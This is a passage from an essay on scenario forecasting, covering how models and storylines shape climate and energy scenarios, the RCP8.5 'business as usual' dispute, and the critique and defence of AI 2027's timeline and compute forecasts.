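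A single probability for a story with four parts is also hard to interpret, because the same figure could come from experts who think every part is likely or from experts who think every part is unlikely. If the four achievements were independent and each had a 70 per cent chance, the probability of all four would be 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent. If they always came together, each would have a chance of only 23 per cent. Added detail usually makes a story more vivid, but it cannot raise the probability that the whole story comes true.

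### Do numbers displace other views?

Garb, Pulver and VanDeveer argued in 2008 that scenario builders had put far more skill into their models than into understanding the stories attached to them. *Socio-technical energy scenarios* (Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues, 2020) quotes their view that the social and political side of a scenario is "as analytically demanding" as the natural systems in the models. On this view, a simple storyline beside a sophisticated model gets less scrutiny than it needs, but the finished scenario still looks rigorous.

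Weimer-Jehle and colleagues then compared 16 energy studies published between 2008 and 2019. They found that repeated revision of story and model was "frequently recommended but rarely executed". They had expected the models to dominate, but leadership was fairly evenly divided. In some projects the modellers designed storylines to suit their models, in others the storyline led, and in others the two had equal weight. This counts against the idea that models generally dominate stories, and against the impression Edward Parson had formed of global assessments. The sample favours that result, though, because it included only studies whose teams had put significant effort into the storylines.

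Displacement can also happen earlier, when people write a story so that a model can use it. Pereira, Morrow and colleagues (2021), in *From fAIrplay to climate wars*, say that small groups of scientists have usually written the storylines of climate scenarios to be turned into model parameters. The models in turn affect what policymakers expect. Nearly all the modelled ways of limiting warming to 1.5 °C include decades of large-scale carbon removal starting around 2030, in which power plants burn crops or wood and bury the carbon dioxide. Modellers did not design these simulations to guide decisions. Critics whom Pereira and colleagues cite accuse policy circles of "magical thinking" for treating the technique as a working plan, despite its harm to food production and wildlife.

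People can use a scenario's numbers and lose sight of its story. RCP8.5, a high-emissions pathway used by climate researchers, is named after its radiative forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. It describes a world with no climate policy and an enormous expansion of coal, but many papers and news reports came to call it "business as usual". Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* in 2020 that people were presenting a worst case as the most likely outcome. Model runs of the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways support their objection. Even without new climate policy, no run of the middle-of-the-road pathway or the regional rivalry pathway reached 8.5 watts per square metre.

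Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues replied that year that total emissions since 2005 had matched RCP8.5 to within about 1 per cent, closer than the other pathways in its set. That is a good reason to use RCP8.5 for the next couple of decades, but a much weaker reason to use it for 2100, because climate pathways, like World3's runs, stay close together for years before they separate. Which pathway the world follows depends on coal use late in the century. Anyone who had read the storyline would have known to ask about coal, which the phrase "business as usual" does not mention.

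### How a forecast travels

Numbers can also narrow the range of views when one group bases its forecast on another's. *Europe 2031*, a scenario about Europe's place in an AI economy, draws heavily on AI 2027 for its compute forecast. However, the later group cut the AI Futures Project's figure of 435 gigawatts by 2030 to about 370 gigawatts by 2031, because it expects a shortage of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits on chips. Its forecast therefore keeps Dean's warning that growth would slow after 2027.

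The group also checked its total against those machines, which it estimates could in theory produce chips drawing 780 to 870 gigawatts from 2026 onwards. The forecast starts from about 30 gigawatts and would require roughly 40 to 44 per cent of the machines' potential output. That is possible, but it would use a great deal of capacity for AI alone.

Other conditions are explicit. The default scenario assumes that companies will build most of the data centres they have announced and that European policy will stay as ambitious as it is now. Measuring in gigawatts also overstates China's share of the world's AI capacity, because its chips use more power for the same work. That share is about 11.5 per cent in gigawatts but only about 5 per cent in H100 equivalents.

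The write-up differs from Dean's forecast in two ways. It says that AI 2027's compute forecast doesn't presuppose the project's other predictions about AI. This is true of the world total except for the small boost Dean expected from AI helping to design chips in 2027. The write-up also describes a slowdown in growth, from 3.4 times a year to around 2.2, as "already observable". Dean had forecast 2.25, while Epoch AI later estimated that the stock of chips was still tripling in 2025. The gap may be because gigawatts grow more slowly than H100e, but a reader can't tell from that sentence whether 2.2 is a measurement or Dean's forecast restated.

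The effect on the total is probably modest. The larger risk is that readers will count two scenarios with similar compute figures as two independent opinions.

### The case for publishing a flawed model

Defenders of AI 2027 reply that critics can make these complaints only because the group published its model. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts several of titotal's points but still thinks the process worked, because the group made its reasoning public, a critic challenged it, and the forecasters changed their dates. He adds that most claims about the future of AI would fail much sooner under the same scrutiny because they rest only on someone's impression.

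The best argument for the model is that readers can check it, and Kokotajlo's own case supports this. He had chosen 2027 before the published forecast existed, so without the forecast his readers would have had the same date and no way to check it for errors. Similarly, Keepin could criticize IIASA's scenarios in detail once he had the inputs, because they also came from a model.

The economist Tyler Cowen concluded from titotal's critique that warnings about AI need formal modelling and traditional peer review. Mowshowitz answered that the critique was peer review. But titotal had at first meant to ignore the forecast and wait for it to fail, and reviewed it only because it kept spreading. A weak model with few readers would have escaped such review, and a popular one is corrected after most people have formed an opinion. The critique appeared in June, too late for people who saw the forecast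 in its first few weeks.

Mowshowitz also objects that titotal holds the forecast to the standards of physics. People have to make decisions about AI whether or not a good model exists, and doing nothing is also a bet on what will happen. titotal would prefer plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty to plans based on a poor model. How much this disagreement matters depends on the decision. If a precaution costs one unit and saves B units if a superhuman coder arrives by the end of 2027, it is worth taking when the chance of that arrival is above 1/B. The corrections cut the chance from about 55 to about 30 per cent under one of the group's methods. The error makes no difference for a precaution that saves five units, because both estimates are above the 20 per cent threshold. But it would have led people to waste money on a precaution that saves two and a half units, for which the threshold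 is 40 per cent.

A wrong forecast does less harm when people's preparations took little time or money and can be reversed. A student deciding whether to read about AI policy for a summer doesn't need the model to be as accurate as one deciding whether to abandon a degree.

### What might help

The simplest remedy is to state the conditions beside the result. But the experiment with relabelled bands suggests that captions would do little, since a label of 25 per cent barely reduced people's trust. Conditions probably work better in a scenario's name, where nobody can quote the result without them. Readers can at least see which assumption to question in the IEA's "Current Policies", but not in "RCP8.5". A name that mentioned coal might have prevented much of the confusion.

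Editable models let readers change the assumptions, as Epoch AI's website does for Davidson's takeoff model. Readers may like such models because they can adjust them, whether or not the models are accurate. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) argues that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, though earlier research had found that they distrust algorithms, especially after seeing them make mistakes. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. Using the algorithm also improved their forecasts, because it was more accurate than they were. Takeoff models have no record of forecasting better than people, so sliders that make readers comfortable with them could do harm.

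*Interaction Modulates Visual Interpretation and Trust in Uncertainty Visualizations* (Hu, Endert and Xiong, 2026) offers some support for this. It compared fixed charts of humidity forecasts with charts that let viewers choose how much uncertainty to see. People trusted the interactive charts more, though they were no more confident in their own predictions. The study is a conference poster whose abstract gives no sample size, and it doesn't report which group predicted better. The most useful thing to do with an editable scenario model is to try to break it. A Reddit user entered a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds, which exposed a weakness that the expected settings had hidden.

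Storylines could also become more rigorous. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues recommend cross-impact balances, the scoring method that exposed the missing cap on new fields in the invented town. Weimer-Jehle developed the method, so the recommendation is not fully independent, but the method forces people to write down why they think one thing leads to another. A large matrix of scores also looks scientific, and could make a storyline seem more credible than it deserves, which is the same objection critics raise about models.

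Writing several stories for each model would make the uncertainty easier to see. In 2019, Pereira and colleagues brought together 19 people, including three science-fiction writers, for five days to imagine futures with carbon removal or with technology that reflects sunlight. The organisers introduced surprises such as the collapse of the permafrost, and the groups marked where a different choice would have led to a different world. The workshop produced a game, *Survive the Century*, which more than 15,000 people played in its first two weeks. The stories also suggested factors that the models leave out, such as whether people trust institutions and whether the promise of a technical fix makes them cut emissions less.

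AI 2027 has two endings, but they split only after the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, so a reader who compares them learns about politics and alignment but nothing about the date. The group already had the material to write a second story in which the coder arrives in 2033, the FutureSearch forecasters' median. That would have shown the disagreement over the date to readers who never open an appendix.
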